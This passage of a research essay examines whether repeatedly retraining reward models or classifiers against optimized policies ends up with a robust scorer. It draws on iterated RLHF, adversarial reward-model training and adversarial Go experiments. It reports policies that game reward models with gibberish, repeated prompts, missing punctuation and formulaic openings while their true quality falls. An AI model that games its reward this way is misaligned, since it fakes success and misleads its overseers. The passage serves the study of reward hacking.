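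The loop may end much sooner, because a retrained classifier usually learns something about pictures beyond the certified radius. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the classifier wrongly accepts everything from 4 to 10, and the first policy finds x = 10. If retraining corrects only the outputs within 0.5 of that anchor, the next policy moves to just below 9.5, and the loop can last 12 rounds. If retraining on x = 10 instead corrects the whole ramp, one round is enough.

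The certificates don't guarantee this kind of learning. For any output outside the certified region, some score function is consistent with every certificate and still gives that output the highest score. So if part of the reachable set contains only unsuitable pictures, the loop will, in the worst case, visit every point of a largest r-separated set in that part.

Two other papers use the same argument to show that a loop must stop. *Counterexample Guided Synthesis of Switched Controllers for Reach-While-Stay Properties* (2015) proves that each failed candidate rules out a ball of fixed radius around it, so a bounded search space runs out after finitely many rounds. *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (2023) gives an explicit limit of (2RL/t + 1)^d steps, where R is the radius of the search region, L a Lipschitz constant,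 t a tolerance and d the dimension. With RL/t = 10 and d = 26, the limit is about 2 × 10³⁴ steps.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats repeated reward-model training as a game in which each new policy is an adversary looking for the biggest exploit. Double oracle is a similar procedure in which both players repeatedly add a best response to the opponent's current strategy. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) constructs games where the number of states is proportional to k, but double oracle can take at least 2^(k−1) rounds, or about a trillion for k = 41. The proof relies on unfavorable starting strategies and unfavorable choices between equally good responses, so double oracle may finish much sooner in typical games.

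Even the packing bound depends on keeping every old certificate. If retraining loses one, the policy can return to a failure that reviewers have already labeled, and the loop could repeat forever. Keeping them all may also be impossible, because neighborhoods with opposite labels can't overlap, and a new failure may be less than 2r from an anchor with the opposite label. The publisher then has to accept smaller radii there or discard outputs from that area.

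### Reward models retrained over several rounds

The closest experiments retrain reward models for language models but compute no certificates. They therefore show how far a classifier generalizes from new labels, which determines whether the loop ends early.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a policy with 410 million parameters. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters chose the better reply in each pair. They then trained a new reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps.

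The loop reduced over-optimization. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy's KL divergence exceeded about 200, while in the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergence. Training each reward model on the data from all rounds worked better than using only the latest data or a sample of constant size. With the smaller reward models, averaging the models from different rounds was no better than using the newest one. Most methods gained less after three rounds, and every method still showed some over-optimization after four.

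Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it over-optimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting partway between the previous round's starting and final weights gave steady improvement on average but couldn't fix the runs that had over-optimized most. A publisher who continues from the current generator to save compute may therefore be unable to correct over-optimization from an early round.

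Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, don't wait for ordinary training to expose failures. They train a separate policy to find replies that one reward model rates highly and a second one rates very poorly. If the first model's score R₁ is above its average for ordinary replies to the same prompt, the adversarial policy receives

R₁ − λR₂,

where R₂ is the second model's score and λ is around 10. A reply with scores of 1 and −3 earns 31, while a reply that both models score 1 earns −9. The search therefore favors replies on which the models disagree, and it will tend to miss any bad reply that both overrate.

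The attack worked on three leading reward models. Human judges confirmed 79% to 100% of the failures it found. One model gave high scores to replies that only repeated the prompt, another to long replies with gibberish in the middle, and the third to replies without punctuation.

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these replies to the training data, each paired with an ordinary reply labeled as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch. The attack was so reliable that they didn't need reviewers. Adding more examples made the final policy worse, possibly because the examples were too similar to each other. They stopped after two rounds, when their attack no longer succeeded.

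A policy trained on the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained on an ordinary reward model. The procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for standard training. But the stopping rule used only one kind of search. Even when that search finds no more bad replies, a different one might, and the two reward models might still share errors.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found that adversarially trained reward models produced better policies. A language model judge preferred these policies' replies, and the policies drifted less from the reference model. Stronger adversarial training brought no significant gain over a medium amount.

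A more recent experiment is less encouraging. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a policy to act as a clinical counselor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward model's score kept rising, but the policy's score on an external benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37, and by the end about 60% of its replies started with "Okay".

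Baldo and colleagues had a list of 20 behaviors that the reward model seemed to encourage. They built about 15,000 new training pairs in which the worse reply showed at least one of these behaviors, and added them to the original 30,000 or so. A new policy exploited the retrained reward model too, mostly in different ways. Ordinary testing would not have revealed this, because the two reward models had almost the same test accuracy, 78.48% and 78.61%. They tried only one round of repair, and later rounds might have done better.

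Their own method leaves the reward model unchanged and corrects its score during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's replies and can propose a penalty for a behavior that the reward model appears to reward. A second model then applies all current penalties to every reply. The benchmark result peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The method can only penalize behavior that has already appeared, and the models that propose and apply the penalties are also learned and may miss some problems.

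*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the reward model fixed. One policy searches it for exploits while a second network, the auditor, learns to recognize them from the reward model's internal activations. When a policy is then trained on the reward model, replies that the auditor flags earn less reward. An auditor trained on one kind of task also helped suppress exploits on others, and this kind of generalization could make a loop end early.

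The publisher could also shorten the rounds until the classifier and the policy learn together. *Cooper* (2025) did this on math problems whose answers a program can check. With a fixed reward model, the policy's accuracy fell from 58% to below 52% at around step 120, while its training reward jumped to nearly 1. With a reward model that kept learning, accuracy ended at 58.05%. In a certified version of this loop, each update to the classifier would invalidate the previous certificates before the engineer could finish replacing them.

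### Testing with policies trained from scratch

A classifier can work well for the policy it was trained alongside and fail for a new one. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) by freezing a learned reward function and training a randomly initialized policy on it.

In one task, McKinney and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot, HalfCheetah, to run. They varied the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the number of human-style comparisons the same. More training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse. They think this happened because a well-trained policy produces mostly good behavior, so the reward function is trained on few examples of the poor behavior that a new policy starts with.

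In a simpler task, the agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original policy rarely visited the other room, so the learned reward function had little data about it and sometimes assigned it a high reward by mistake. Some new policies went there and earned almost nothing. In this task, averaging five reward functions led all the new policies to do at least as well as the original ones. These tasks are small and have simple true rewards, so averaging may not work for large models.

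So a clean review of the current generator gives the publisher weak evidence about the classifier. A better test is to freeze the classifier, train several new generators from different random starting weights, and have reviewers judge their pictures.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran a test of this kind on reward functions they had repaired with preference labels. New policies came close to the best possible performance in the traffic control, pandemic policy and blood sugar management environments. In the blood sugar task, however, performance got worse when training continued for many more steps than the repair had used. The researchers recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as in the repair.

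### Go programs that lose to new opponents

Go is a favorable setting for such a loop. The rules determine the winner, so labeling takes no extra work, and the best programs play far better than any human. Yet earlier research had found an opponent that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in 97% of games. It used a *cyclic attack*, which causes the program to lose a large ring-shaped group of stones. Amateurs can learn to defend against it.

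Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, alternated between training an opponent to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that opponent. After nine rounds, the defended KataGo won almost all its games against the opponents from earlier rounds when it had enough time to search. They then trained new opponents against it, and also attacked a version built on a different kind of network, a vision transformer, and official versions of KataGo. KataGo's developer had been adding positions from known attacks to the official versions' training since December 2022.

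The table shows how often the new opponents won. Visits measure how much the defended program searches before each move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level with about 64 or more visits, while the vision transformer needs many more. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

| Defense | New opponent | Visits | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine rounds | Continued from the loop | 65,536 | 42% |
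| Nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Official version, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Official version, December 2023 | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Official version, December 2023 | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Official version, May 2024 | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

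Training the separate opponent took less than 5% of the compute used for the defended program. KataGo's developer pointed out in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Beyond the Board* that this opponent still relied on a cyclic attack. The variants found in different rounds look similar to people and are about equally easy for them to stop. The program seems to have learned to handle particular shapes without learning the general rule, so each round removed only a small part of the problem.

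Someone who stopped after a round in which the opponent did poorly might have wrongly concluded that the program was safe. The opponents in rounds five, six and eight did relatively poorly, but the final opponent beat the defended programs from all three rounds, even when those programs searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues think the three weaker opponents had got stuck during training.

Certificates for old failures would have made little difference, since the program already beat its earlier opponents but was vulnerable to new attacks. The analogy with the publisher's classifier is loose, because these opponents were trying to make the program lose, whereas the generator is optimized only to score well and might never find such failures.

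### Rarer and more expensive failures

One can reply that the loop doesn't have to end. If each round makes failures rarer or harder to find, training may eventually stop finding them in practice.

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) provides some evidence for this. People trying to write text that fooled a safety classifier needed 20 minutes per success against the original classifier and 44 minutes after adversarial training, which is 2.2 times as long (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). Ten rounds that each doubled the time would multiply it by about a thousand, but a single doubling doesn't show that the next round would double it again, and the gains in Wolf and colleagues' experiment shrank from round to round.

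The Go results are mixed. At 4,096 visits, the separately trained opponent still won only 4% of games after 1,401 GPU days, so the defense greatly increased the compute that attack needed. At 256 visits, an opponent won more than 60% of games after 500 GPU days, less than the original attack had needed to learn to beat the undefended program. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think faster ways of finding varied attacks might eventually make a full defense possible.

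Making wrongly accepted outputs rarer helps most if the publisher uses best-of-N. If they become ten times rarer under the reference policy, the publisher can draw ten times as many pictures with the same bound on the risk, while the bound for a KL budget improves much less. The publisher can't use the labels from the loop to measure how much rarer these outputs have become, because the labeled outputs come from optimized policies.

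The loop also slows down as failures become rarer. If one accepted picture in a million is unsuitable, reviewers who spend ten seconds on each picture find an unsuitable one about every 2,800 hours of review, so the classifier gets almost no new failures to learn from. Targeted searches like Bukharin and colleagues' can find failures faster, but only the kinds they are designed to find.

Unlike someone defending against an outside attacker, the publisher controls the search. It can fix the generator's size and the number of training steps, train several new generators within those limits, and have reviewers check the results. A classifier may be good enough if its failures are too hard to find within those limits, even if many remain. The evidence no longer applies if someone later trains a larger generator, or trains the same one for longer.
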